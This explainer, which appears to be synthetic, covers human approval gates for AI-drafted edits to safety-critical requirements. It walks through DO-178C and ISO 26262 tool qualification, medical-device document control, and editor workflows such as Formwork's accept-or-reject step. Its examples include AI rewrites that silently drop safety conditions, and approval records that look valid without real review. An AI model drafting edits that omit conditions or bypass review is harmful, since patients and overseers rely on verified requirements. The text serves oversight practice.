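# Human approval of AI-proposed edits to safety-critical engineering documents

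## Safety-critical documents, baselines and approval gates

Under the rule of human approval, an AI assistant may draft a change to an engineering document, but the change has no effect until a named person accepts it. The rule applies to documents for safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can injure or kill, such as flight controls, railway signals, nuclear reactors and medical pumps. It extends change control, which engineers practiced long before AI could draft edits.

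One example is the infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes pumps whose software may exceed 100,000 lines and controls the user interface, the infusion rate and key safety functions. The FDA judged that comprehensive system testing of software was beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. Realistic tests also require a finished prototype, which usually arrives late in development. People therefore have to find many mistakes by reading documents.

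### What the documents do

Requirements state what a system must do, in numbered sentences that testers can check one by one. A hazard analysis is a structured search for ways the system could cause harm, and engineers derive safety requirements from it. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a case study of a syringe pump, uses four columns in its analysis: hazard, sequence of events, hazardous situation, and harm. A made-up row might begin with excess flow, continue with a valve that sticks while the pump is delivering an extra dose, and end with a patient who stops breathing. Engineers would derive an alarm requirement from that row. Pump makers can start from the Generic Infusion Pump project, which, as the University of Pennsylvania describes it, identifies hazards, causes and control measures common to all medical infusion pumps.

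In *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, Umer (2025) explains how design descriptions and test documents follow from requirements under DO-178C, the guidance aviation authorities use to certify airborne software. High-level requirements define what the software must do without prescribing how. The design description gives the software's architecture and its low-level requirements, which contain the detailed logic. Programmers turn that logic into code, and test documents list the inputs, steps and expected results used to check whether the code meets the requirements. Trace links connect all of these in both directions, so an engineer can trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it or find the tests for a given requirement. More evidence is required when a failure could do more harm. Level A software, whose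 failure could destroy an aircraft, has 71 objectives, while Level D software, whose failure would have minor effects, has 26.

Mistakes can also spread along trace links, because much of the checking compares one document with the document above it. If a high-level requirement contains a wrong number, designers can carry the number into the logic, programmers can implement it without a bug, and testers can confirm that the software meets the requirement.

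In *AI as Consumer and Participant*, Ji (2026) asked a Claude model to derive a brake requirement from an example in the specification of SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems. In the example, a vehicle stops from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. Constant deceleration from speed v to rest over distance d is v²/2d, so stopping from 27.8 m/s in 10 m requires 38.6 m/s². This is about 3.9 times the acceleration of gravity and more than tyre grip allows on any surface. The model's output included a warning that no brake could achieve this, but its draft requirement was still based on the impossible values. If an engineer kept the draft without the warning, the brake requirement would be useless even though its trace link was valid.

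Less obvious mistakes turned up in Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020), a public specification for a mock pump that gives a patient an extra dose of pain relief, called a bolus, at the press of a button. Manufacturers keep the specifications of real pumps confidential. In *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements*, Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024) translated the mock pump's core functions by hand into formal logic and checked them with an automated reasoner. The passage on excessive flow calls for an alarm after 10 seconds, but the requirement that engineers derived from it allows 1 minute. The same passage says the pump should stop, while the alarm table has it slow to a trickle that keeps the vein open. A trace link connected the requirement to its source throughout, but such a link only records that two passages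 are related and doesn't ensure that they agree.

The reasoner also exposed a missing rule. The specification caps the amount of drug a patient may receive over a set period, and the pump must refuse a bolus that would break the cap, but there was no matching rule for the basal flow, the slow infusion that continues between boluses. Shortly after start-up, the period includes time before the pump was running, when the patient received nothing, so there seems to be plenty of room for boluses. As the period moves forward, that empty time drops out while the basal flow continues, and the total can pass the safe maximum. In one simulated run, the pump refused the third of three boluses and no overdose occurred. When Vašíček and colleagues moved the same three requests closer to start-up, the patient received too much. The specification's authors confirmed that they had left the rule out by accident.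 The repair would have cost much more if nobody had noticed the omission until the design or the code.

### Baselines and change control

People cannot design and test against a document that keeps changing, so projects freeze their documents at agreed points. In *Configuration Management*, Madachy, Snoderly and colleagues describe a baseline as the current approved configuration of a system, fixed at a point in the system's life cycle and generally changed only through a formal procedure. In NASA's software life cycle, a formal review closes each phase, and the previous baseline plus all approved changes becomes the baseline for the next phase.

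Before AI, a change involved an author, an independent reviewer, an approver and a record. The author filed a request describing the change, the reason for it, the affected items and the estimated effect on cost, risk and schedule. NASA's *SWE-082*, a requirement on authorising software changes, requires a project manager to identify who may authorise a change and who may make it, and the accompanying guidance separates the people who propose changes from those who authorise them. A small group may decide on routine development changes, while a larger board decides on changes that affect the whole system. On a small project one person can act as the board, but for a safety-critical change NASA wants at least one other person, such as a safety engineer, to take part in the review. Its sample log marks each request as pending, approved, deferred or rejected.

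DO-178C similarly requires that the people who verify a piece of software be different from those who wrote it. At the aerospace company that Umer studied, five to ten developers wrote the flight-control software, and separate groups of three to five specialists handled configuration management, quality assurance, testing and liaison with the certification authority. The company recorded the reason for every approved change and an assessment of its impact so that it could reconstruct any certified version later.

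The law requires medical device manufacturers to have a quality system. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), in force since 2 February 2026, incorporates the international standard ISO 13485:2016 and requires risk management.

### The approval gate

In this procedure, an AI assistant acts as an author that drafts changes quickly. If it also has permission to write to the controlled file, it can draft a change and make it official in a single step. An approval gate separates these steps by stopping a proposed change in the workflow until an authorised person accepts it. The change remains a proposed edit until the commit, the act that makes it part of the controlled document. A commit may involve pressing an accept button, merging two file versions or signing the document.

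An approval gate has three parts. Change highlighting shows what the edit adds, deletes or replaces in the current text, so the reviewer doesn't have to reread everything or trust the assistant's summary. A pending-review mark is a visible or stored status showing that nobody has approved a passage yet. It helps keep colleagues from copying a proposed number into a design as if it were settled. A block on automatic commits prevents the assistant from changing the controlled document without the approver's consent, which the highlighting and the mark cannot do.

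Ji proposes a similar arrangement to protect the engineering record. AI-assisted content must remain distinguishable from human-authored content, be labeled as a proposal, and pass a defined review before it joins the authoritative record. Otherwise, Ji argues, unreviewed proposals accumulate, and later AI sessions treat them as established fact and build on them. This mechanism is plausible, but Ji's position paper doesn't test the arrangement.

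Many gates also keep a provenance record, which stores who or what wrote a passage, with which model and inputs, and who approved it.

### One edit, from proposal to commit

Suppose a manufacturer has adopted the mock pump's specification as version 1.0 of its own requirements. Requirement R6.4.0(4) calls for an alarm when a patient's bolus flows too fast for more than 1 minute, or immediately if the pump goes into free flow. The edit that follows is a fictional change to this real requirement.

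An engineer asks an AI assistant to make the alarm requirements match their source passages. The assistant proposes replacing "1 minute" with "10 seconds". The edit is marked *proposed, pending review*. The document is still *version 1.0, approved*, so anyone who opens it to design the alarm will find "1 minute". The provenance record contains the engineer's request, the name of the model and the passages it read.

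A second engineer opens the edit, and its status becomes *under review*. The display strikes out the old figure and highlights the new one. It would do the same if the assistant had written "10 minutes", so the reviewer has to follow the trace links to check the figure. The source passage supports 10 seconds, and the alarm table lists death as the potential harm, with immediate onset. The reviewer then tests the delay against a simulation in which Vašíček and colleagues used a bolus of 1 millilitre delivered at 1 millilitre per minute. That bolus ends after a minute, so an alarm that waits for more than a minute of excess flow could never interrupt it. However, a shorter delay may produce more false alarms, each of which cuts the patient's pain relief to a trickle.

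While reading the source passage, the reviewer also notices that two passages conflict on whether the pump should halt. The screen did not highlight the conflict because it highlights only changes, and the assistant had changed neither passage. The reviewer files a separate change request for the conflict and recommends the proposed edit. The edit's status is now *reviewed, awaiting approval*, and the document remains *version 1.0, approved*.

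A safety engineer with authority over the requirements signs the edit, and its status becomes *approved*. In some workflows the signature would itself commit the edit, but here it allows the software to merge it. The document becomes *version 1.1, approved*, which specifies 10 seconds, and version 1.0 goes into the archive. The design still contains a one-minute timer, and a test still waits one minute before it expects an alarm. The trace links lead to both, and each needs its own change request.

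Whether an approval gate meets the older standard of change control depends on who gives the approval. If the engineer who requested the edit had also given the final approval, a human would have approved it, but nobody independent would have reviewed it.

### Three jobs for one gate

The safety engineer's signature makes a named person, not the model, responsible for the 10 seconds. Ji uses this point to defend AI assistants for safety-critical work, arguing that the existing structure of accountability doesn't change if every assertion in the record comes from a named human. A signature can assign responsibility even when the signer has barely read the edit.

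The gate may also justify using an unqualified tool, meaning one that lacks the evidence some safety standards require before engineers rely on its output unchecked. Umer explains that DO-178C requires this evidence when an organisation wants to use a tool's output without full manual verification. People can do that verification at the gate, which also leaves a record that they did it.

A reviewer catches an error only by noticing that an edit is wrong and stopping it. Researchers can measure how often this happens, for instance by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, and counting how many the reviewers find. The argument for using an unqualified tool implicitly depends on this rate, because verification that misses most mistakes is a weak substitute for a reliable tool. The approval record can look the same whether the reviewer found every mistake or none. The cases below therefore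 test error-catching separately from responsibility and from the argument about unqualified tools.

Automation bias and approval fatigue can make a reviewer less likely to catch a bad edit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or overlook what it omits, instead of judging independently. For example, a reviewer might approve the 10 seconds merely because the assistant proposed them. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many requests, most of them harmless. A reviewer may read the first edit of the afternoon carefully but only glance at the fortieth.

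## The tool qualification rules: why unqualified AI may draft but a person must verify

Safety standards dealt with unreliable tools long before language models could write requirements. A fault in a compiler, code generator or test program can put a mistake into a product or hide an existing one. The standards for aircraft and cars let a project either check the tool's output or qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that its output can be trusted unchecked. A general language model is a poor candidate for qualification, so a project that uses one to draft requirements has to check its output.

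### Aviation: verify the output or qualify the tool

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, which covers airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. If people do verify the output, the tool needs no qualification, however unreliable it is. A companion document, DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (RTCA, 2011), sets out how to qualify a tool. RTCA, a US standards body, defines tools broadly enough to include any program that helps produce or modify another program, its data or its documentation. An AI assistant that edits requirements is therefore a tool even if it never works on code.

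The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, accepts both documents as one way to show that software meets its regulations, but neither is law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) requires applicants who choose this way to follow it in every applicable respect. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives nearly the same guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. A manufacturer could propose another way for an AI tool but would have to persuade the authority to accept it.

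The amount of evidence depends on what the tool can do wrong and on how critical the software is. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, explains the three criteria in section 12.2:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that it could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification and could miss an error, if the project also uses its results to justify cutting some other verification or development work.
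- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error but doesn't carry that extra reliance.

The criterion and the software level determine the tool qualification level, which runs from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A criterion 1 tool needs TQL-1 for Level A software and TQL-4 for Level D. Stricter levels take much more work. *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, lists 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5. The forum is a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and its papers inform engineers but don't set policy. At TQL-5, a project treats the tool as a black box and supplies no evidence of how its developers built it.

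The forum includes requirements among the outputs through which a criterion 1 tool could introduce an error. An assistant that drafts requirements for Level A flight controls would therefore need TQL-1, including evidence about its development, if nobody verified the drafts. Developers of a conventional code generator can specify what each function should do and test it against that specification. A language model learns its behaviour in training, and there is no comparable specification for how it rewrites a sentence. An assistant that only comments on requirements needs less strict qualification because it can miss an error but can't insert one.

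A qualification would also be hard to keep. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, gives the conditions under which DO-330 lets a project reuse an earlier qualification. The applicant must prove that the qualification level, life-cycle data, operating environment, operational requirements and tool version are all identical. If the tool itself has changed, an impact analysis determines how much to redo. Vendors often replace hosted language models, so a project would have to freeze one version or keep repeating parts of the qualification.

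That leaves verification, which DO-178C defines in detail. Reviewers of high-level requirements must establish that the requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, can be tested, follow the project's standards, trace to their sources and contain accurate algorithms. An engineer who accepts a highlighted sentence because it seems sensible has checked few of these properties.

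Pothon explains that a qualified code generator can let a project reduce its testing, but an unqualified one cannot, even if its output is verified. By the same logic, an unqualified AI assistant can save time writing a requirement, but the project must still do all the verification that a human draft would need.

The rules partly allow a project to pass the checking to a second tool. Pothon describes an unqualified code generator whose output is compared with that of a second generator. The second generator and the comparison program together need only TQL-5 if they replace no more than some of the source code checks. However, the two generators must be dissimilar, meaning that developers have taken measures to stop them from making the same mistake. Two programs that share a library may not count as dissimilar.

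Using a second language model to check the first is doubtful because it could make the same error and approve it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, who found that the models' errors were substantially correlated, even between larger, more accurate models from different providers.

An ordinary checking program is a better candidate for qualification than a language model, and a language model could even write it. *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2017) explains that when a project builds a tool to TQL-1 through TQL-4, someone must verify the output of any unqualified program that helped build it, or that program must be qualified too. This obligation doesn't apply at TQL-5. An engineer could ask a language model to write a program that checks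 whether every timing value in a document matches its source table, then qualify the program at TQL-5 by showing that it works. A person would still have to judge whether the requirement itself was right.

### Cars: how much damage, and how likely is someone to notice?

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers tools in part 8, clause 11. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that carmakers, like aircraft makers, must either verify a tool's output by hand or use a qualified tool. The tool's user is fully responsible for its qualification, which holds only for a specific application. A vendor can supply a kit of test reports and descriptions, but a vendor's certificate isn't enough to qualify the tool for a particular braking project.

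Clause 11 has the project rate each use of a tool on two scales. Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If the project can argue that this is impossible, the rating is TI1, and in every other case it is TI2. Tool error detection (TD) concerns the project's confidence that it would prevent the malfunction or detect the wrong output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and everything else is TD3. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

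| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is slightly misleading, since TCL3 marks the tools that need the most additional evidence. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

Suppose a braking requirement reads, "The brake controller shall reach the requested pressure within 200 milliseconds of a request from the pedal or the emergency braking function." An engineer asks an AI assistant to shorten it, and the assistant proposes, "The brake controller shall reach the requested pressure within 200 milliseconds of a pedal request." The new sentence is clear and testable, but it no longer limits the response time when the car brakes by itself. If the project adopted it, a slow response to an emergency request could cause a collision without violating any written requirement. The assistant is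 rated TI2 because it can introduce an error into a safety-related product.

Suppose first that the project claims TD1 based on human review. To support this claim, a second engineer compares every rewrite with the original sentence and with the hazard analysis entries that led to it. A separate team derives the tests from the vehicle's top-level requirements, so the missing condition would also show up as a mismatch between the tests and the rewritten sentence. These measures let the project defend its claim of high confidence that such errors will be caught. TI2 and TD1 give TCL1, so the project may use the assistant without qualifying it.

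Now suppose an auditor finds that, on the same project, the reviewer approved sixty rewrites in an hour without a comment, and the testers worked from the rewritten sentences. Their tests pass because the text no longer mentions emergency braking. Somebody might still notice the omission, but only by luck, and TD3 is the ISO 26262 rating for errors that a project can detect only at random. TI2 and TD3 give TCL3, so the assistant now needs qualification, although neither the model nor the proposed edit has changed. When the right rating is in doubt, the standard recommends the more cautious one.

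Clause 11 lists four ways to qualify a tool: a record of successful use, an assessment of how its developers built it, validation by testing, and development to a safety standard. It recommends the last two most strongly for the most safety-critical vehicle functions. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes validating a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible states for violations, by running it on a set of test cases to demonstrate its accuracy. The paper treats a subset of the possible cases as sufficient. It also states that only TCL1 is adequate for safety-critical use, which is stricter than clause 11, since a project may use a TCL2 or TCL3 tool once it has qualified it.

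A subset of cases is weaker evidence for a language model, because the model may give different answers to the same request and can fail on a sentence that differs slightly from one it handled well. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) warns that other means rarely catch errors in the tools engineers use to train neural networks, so several of these tools could be classified as TCL2 or TCL3. A missing condition in a fluent requirement is also hard to catch, because the requirement looks finished. The discussion of AI-drafted hazard analyses below covers a proposal to qualify the whole workflow, including reviewers, instead of the tool alone, and the discussion of automated checks covers NVIDIA's classification of an AI requirements reviewer.

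### Proving that the review happened and worked

A project can therefore use an unqualified language model only if a person reviews its output, and the project must be able to show that the review took place and was good enough to support the rating. Under ISO 26262, the project records this argument in a tool evaluation report, where an assessor can challenge it.

In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a talk on software for space and aviation, Seres (2025) says that a project using a language model as an unqualified tool must be able to trace all the data the model generated and must track the review status of its advice. Otherwise the project would need a DO-330 qualification, which he considers currently infeasible for language models. He also wants the project to declare its use of language models in the software product assurance plan, the document in which a European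 space project explains how it will control quality. Seres was presenting his own company's tool for this kind of work, and he gave no measurements to support his claim that continuous checking offsets the additional review work. His argument for traceability doesn't depend on the product, though, because a project that can't tell which passages a model drafted can't show that anybody verified them.

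Traceability shows that a review took place, but the review may still have been poor. Seres gives an example of a flaw that a hurried reviewer could easily miss. An engineer asks a language model to write tests for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The generated test runs the function on the reading 1000 and compares the result with an expected value, but it gets that value by running the same function on the same reading. The test therefore passes whenever the function gives the same answer twice, so it can't detect a wrong temperature. If a reviewer sees it pass and approves it, this useless test will still have a complete provenance record and a named approver.

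ISO 26262 doesn't give a number for "high confidence", but a project can test its reviewers with seeded errors. Tan's formula for automated gates also works here. If reviewers catch all of k seeded errors, the project can be 95 percent confident that their true miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. Catching 30 out of 30 would put that limit at 9.5 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, reviewers would have to catch 299 out of 299. The calculation assumes that each error is equally likely to be missed and that catching one doesn't affect the next. It also doesn't account for real errors that are subtler than the seeded ones. Few projects will run a trial of that size, so most claims of TD1 will rest on arguments about the process instead of a measured rate.

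### Does a named person's acceptance settle the matter?

Ji argues that a named human answers for every assertion in the record, and he also appeals to precedent. Safety-critical industries already let engineers use tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, provided that qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. He puts language models used for drafting and answering questions in the same category. Engineers also often reconstruct the reasons for a design shortly before the authority asks for them. Ji expects that making them record each reason and its status at the time of the decision would produce earlier and more reliable evidence for certification.

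Ji limits his argument to the model of the system that engineers consult and build on, and excludes the certified documents and the certification process. The requirements in a controlled baseline are closer to certification than most of the material he has in mind. His comparison with uncertified tools also holds only if qualified people verify the outputs, which someone who signs without checking has not done.

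Tan keeps accountability and correctness apart. He divides an engineering workflow into units and gives each one a rule for how AI may take part. Where a computer can check an AI draft against written criteria, a deterministic check decides. Where it cannot, an authorised person has to accept the draft before release. For this second arrangement Tan requires a record of four things:

- who the person was and what authority they had
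- the act of acceptance
- which contributions came from an AI
- the person's reasons and the evidence they consulted

If any of these is missing, the unit isn't ready for AI and people keep using the existing process. If all are present, Tan claims only that no AI draft is released without an authorised person's recorded acceptance. He makes no claim about how likely the accepted draft is to be correct.

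A review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone doesn't prevent it. Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it explained them, right or wrong. An assistant that attaches a persuasive reason to every proposed edit could therefore make the reviewer's job harder.

Tan also ran into the problem in his own case study, a stress analysis of a section of an aluminium wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. An AI helped draft the criteria for judging the results, and Tan approved them before any results existed. A stress value had to be below its limit and change by no more than 5 percent when the computer model divided the spar into smaller pieces. The criteria made an exception for the clamped root of the spar, where Tan expected an artificial peak. The highest stress in the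 flange outside that zone turned up at the other end, at the corner where the load enters. Refining the model raised it from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, an increase of 35 percent. The higher value was still only about half the yield limit of 469 megapascals, but it didn't pass because it hadn't settled.

Tan's recorded approval hadn't closed the gap, whether it came from the AI's draft or from his own thinking. The stability rule, which he had fixed in advance and declined to adjust afterwards, prevented a false pass. The study has a single author who also acted as the reviewer, so it can't show how often such gaps get through, but this one case shows that an approved criterion can be incomplete.

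For recurring work, Tan derives a condition under which an AI with a gate does at least as well as the process it replaces. Let P be the share of AI drafts that the gate admits, and q the old process's error rate on the same tasks. Among the admitted drafts, let η be the share that fail the written criteria and γ the share that satisfy the criteria but miss what the requirement really demands. If the project handles the rejected cases as well as before, then

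improvement in the share of correct results ≥ P × (q − η − γ).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the old process gets 5 percent of requirements wrong and the gate admits 80 percent of the drafts. If η is 2 percent and γ is 1 percent, the share of correct requirements rises by at least 0.8 × (5 − 2 − 1), or 1.6 percentage points. If η is 6 percent instead, this lower bound falls to −1.6 points, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed.

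Tan doesn't extend this comparison to human gates. An approval record doesn't bound η, the quantity that matters most. The assumption about rejected cases is also doubtful when people do the judging, because an engineer who has just rejected a bad draft may write a worse replacement than one who never saw it. He suggests that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the AI's version, which could reduce this effect, but his guarantee doesn't depend on it.

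A digital signature doesn't remove the need for a person to verify the work. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record of the AI sessions behind each change to a program. They note that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its statements are true or complete. Their format requires an accountable owner but makes the human reviewer optional, and their sample record names the same person as both. Such a record would satisfy Ji's demand for a named human but would not be evidence of independent review.

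Signatures alone therefore do not prove that a project has done the verification DO-178C requires, or justify the confidence that a TD1 rating depends on.

### Medical devices: document approval and electronic signatures

The rules for medical devices cover document approval in more detail. Clause 4.2.4 of ISO 13485, the standard behind the FDA's quality system rules, requires a manufacturer to review documents for adequacy and approve them before issue. It must also re-approve them after an update, identify the changes and the current revision, and prevent the unintended use of obsolete versions. These duties are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

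A change must also go to the function that approved the original document, or to another designated function with access to the background information needed for the decision. For the pump alarm in the earlier example, the approval gate would therefore need to give the approver access to the source passage, the alarm table and the hazard analysis, as well as the highlighted change.

The ISO 13485 counterpart to tool qualification is clause 4.1.6. A manufacturer must validate software used in its quality management system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. An assistant that edits controlled documents plausibly falls under this clause. Unlike DO-178C, the clause has no exemption for software whose output somebody verifies, though a manufacturer can argue that careful review lowers the risk and justifies lighter validation.

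US manufacturers that approve documents electronically must also follow the FDA's rules on electronic records and signatures (21 CFR Part 11). Each signature belongs to one individual whose identity the organisation has verified, so an AI agent can't hold one. The signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The signature must be linked to its record so that no one can copy it onto another document by ordinary means.

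Part 11 also supports blocking automatic commits. It requires systems to keep a time-stamped audit trail in which new entries don't obscure old ones and, where appropriate, to enforce the permitted order of steps. A document system that let an assistant commit an edit before the approver signed would violate its own order of steps.

None of this requires the signer to read carefully. A signature without biometrics requires two components, such as a user name and a password, but if the same person signs several records in one continuous session, the later signatures need only one. An engineer approving forty AI-proposed edits in one session can therefore enter both components for the first edit and only the password for the other thirty-nine. All forty signatures would be valid, but they would not show how many of the edits the engineer understood.

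### The EU AI Act and a technical specification for AI-based tools

Article 14 of the EU AI Act seems at first to provide a legal basis for the approval gate. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

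However, the article applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary drafting assistant probably isn't one. Under the act as adopted in 2024, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a separate list, which includes serving as a safety component in the operation of road traffic or the supply of electricity. An assistant that rewrites a braking requirement isn't a component of the car and performs no function while the car is moving. Its mistakes in the documents can still make the car unsafe, and someone could argue that this indirect danger makes it a safety component, but that would stretch the definition, which refers to components of a product or an AI system.

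The act also leaves most of its high-risk requirements for cars and aircraft to sector laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly even to an AI system on board. A manufacturer may still use Article 14's list as a guide for training reviewers. For most drafting tools, though, the duty to verify comes from engineering standards and document control rules.

Those standards have a gap in how they cover AI. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which several industries base their own, sorts support tools into three classes by their effect on the finished software. The lowest class is for tools whose output can't contribute to the executable program, such as text editors and requirements tools that don't generate code. A word processor fits that description. An AI assistant built into the word processor could be put in the same class, although it writes the content of requirements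 that programmers will later turn into code. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, uses similar classes.

Annex C of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a technical specification on functional safety and AI systems, covers AI-based tools. The specification was still a draft in 2025. Even once published, a technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and committees use the format when agreement or experience is still incomplete. Neither DO-178C (2011) nor the current edition of ISO 26262 (2018) refers to it, because both predate it. A carmaker could cite the annex to support its reasoning, but it would still have to rate its AI assistant under clause 11 and defend the claim that its reviewers would catch a missing condition.

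## The accept-or-reject editor: Formwork and how proposed changes are shown

Engineers usually verify AI drafts in a text editor, and how the editor displays a change determines which parts are easy to notice. Formwork, made by OpenRegulatory, is an editor and quality management system that medical device manufacturers use for procedures, requirements, hazards and tests. A document in Formwork moves from draft to under review to approved, and nobody can edit an approved version in place.

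### From request to accepted draft

OpenRegulatory's *Editing with AI* (2026) describes the basic process. The user opens a draft and chooses "Edit with AI", which opens a sidebar. The option doesn't appear on approved documents, so to change one, the user must first create a new draft version. The user then types a request in ordinary language, such as replacing "must" with "shall" throughout or halving the length of a section without losing any requirement.

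The AI answers with a short summary, and the document view switches to a comparison that marks removed text and highlights added text. Formwork doesn't change the draft until the user presses Accept. If the user presses Reject, it discards the suggestion. The user can also send a follow-up request, such as "shorter", and the AI builds on its last suggestion. If the user closes the sidebar without deciding, Formwork offers to load the pending suggestion again later. Someone who comes back to it after a week should reread the whole comparison, because the draft or the reason for the request may have changed.

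Accept and Reject apply to the whole suggestion. One request to replace a word throughout a document may produce forty replacements, and an engineer who agrees with thirty-nine of them has to either ask for another version or accept all forty and fix the wrong one by hand. Making narrow requests is the simplest way to keep the comparison short enough to read properly.

Pressing Accept changes only the draft. The approved version stays the same until the draft passes the company's normal review. The engineer who requested the edit and the reviewers therefore both decide on it. The engineer knows what the edit was meant to achieve but isn't independent. The reviewers may be independent, but they see the AI's wording only after it has been merged into the draft with everyone else's. The engineer might accept quickly because reviewers will check the text later, while the reviewers might assume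 the engineer has already checked it.

According to OpenRegulatory's *AI Usage & Limits*, "Edit with AI" is available on every draft written in Formwork without an administrator switching it on. Manufacturers therefore get the AI editor even if they have not decided to use AI, and those that validate Formwork under clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485 should consider the editor too.

### Drafts that skip the accept button

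Formwork's AI Assistant, a chat that can search the company's documents, writes directly into a draft with no accept-or-reject step. OpenRegulatory's *Drafting Documents & Records with AI* gives the example of a user asking to extend a retention period in an approved procedure from 10 to 15 years. The assistant creates a new draft version with that change and leaves the approved version as it was. OpenRegulatory advises users to compare the draft with the previous version to check that the assistant made only the requested change. It also tells them to read the parts they didn't ask for, because the assistant fills gaps with plausible text.

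Formwork puts an AI badge on these drafts, which works as a loose pending-review mark. According to OpenRegulatory's *MCP Tools Reference*, the badge stays until a person edits, approves or releases the item. The absence of a badge therefore doesn't mean that anyone has checked the text, since an engineer can remove the badge by correcting a comma on the first page of a twenty-page draft without reading the other nineteen.

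Formwork separately stores whether an AI created the item, and when. This helps trace the text's origin only if the AI wrote the first version. If the AI rewrites a requirement that a person created, and an engineer then corrects a comma, neither mark shows that an AI was involved. Both marks also cover a whole item, so a reviewer can't tell from them which sentence came from the AI.

The document's status is a more dependable sign. The AI can't edit a document under review, and it can never approve, reject or release anything. It can send a draft to reviewers and withdraw the request while they are still deciding.

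Users can also connect outside assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI tools with other software. According to OpenRegulatory's *Connect Your Own AI via MCP*, the badge then names the tool, as in "Created by Claude Code". The same restrictions on approval apply, but an assistant with write access can do some things outside the draft process. It can amend a released record, such as meeting minutes, if it adds a comment explaining the amendment, and Formwork keeps a read-only copy of the earlier version. It can also post comments, which carry no badge and appear as if the user had written them, so a colleague could mistake an AI's remark for the engineer's own judgement.

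### Modes, names and reasons in other editors

Nutrient sells a toolkit for building document editors with AI functions. Its *Review and approval in Document Authoring AI* sets out a default policy for three modes. In Edit mode the AI's changes take effect immediately, in Review mode they become tracked changes, and in View mode the application blocks them. The application's code has to apply this policy, and Nutrient recommends that the code take the mode from the editor instead of letting the model choose. But if an engineer switches to Edit mode to fix a typo and forgets to switch back, the next AI edit takes effect without approval. This is one reason for the blocks outside the editor that the next section covers.

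Nutrient tells developers to use the signed-in user's name as the author of tracked changes. If they do, the AI's wording can appear under the engineer's name. If nobody sets a name, the author may appear as "Anonymous". A reviewer can't tell from either label that a model wrote the text.

Revise, a general document editor, handles this better. Its *Reviewing AI Changes* explains that the built-in AI agent's suggestions are labeled "Revise", and hovering over the label shows which model made the change. Outside agents appear under their own names. A safety-critical document also needs the name of the person who accepted the edit.

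Some tools attach reasons to their edits. QVscribe, from QRA Corp, checks the quality of requirements in Word, Excel and specialised tools such as DOORS NG, Polarion and Jama. QRA Corp's *ReqWriter* describes the tool's rewriting function, which highlights suggested changes, explains them and lets the reviewer accept, edit or reject them. The rewrites follow a company's own rules, guidance from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), and EARS, a set of sentence patterns for requirements. Nutrient's toolkit can also make the AI attach a comment to each edit, but in Edit mode the comment explains a change that has already taken effect.

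A reason for an edit is useful if the reviewer can check it. For example, a reviewer can easily confirm "Changed 'should' to 'shall' because the company's style rules require it." But the explanation may not mention a condition that the rewrite lost, and a sentence can follow the EARS patterns while leaving out half of what the original required.

### One dropped condition, shown three ways

Suppose an infusion pump's specification contains this invented requirement:

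> If the air sensor detects a bubble in the line, or if the sensor stops responding, the pump should make sure that the drug flow is stopped within 1 second.

An engineer asks an AI to tighten the wording, and it proposes:

> The pump shall stop the drug flow within 1 second of detecting an air bubble in the line.

The new sentence is better written because it is shorter and "shall" makes clear that the requirement is binding. However, it no longer covers a failed sensor, as the original did. A pump with a dead sensor could keep running, unable to detect a bubble on its way to the patient's bloodstream.

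With deletions visible, the reviewer sees both versions:

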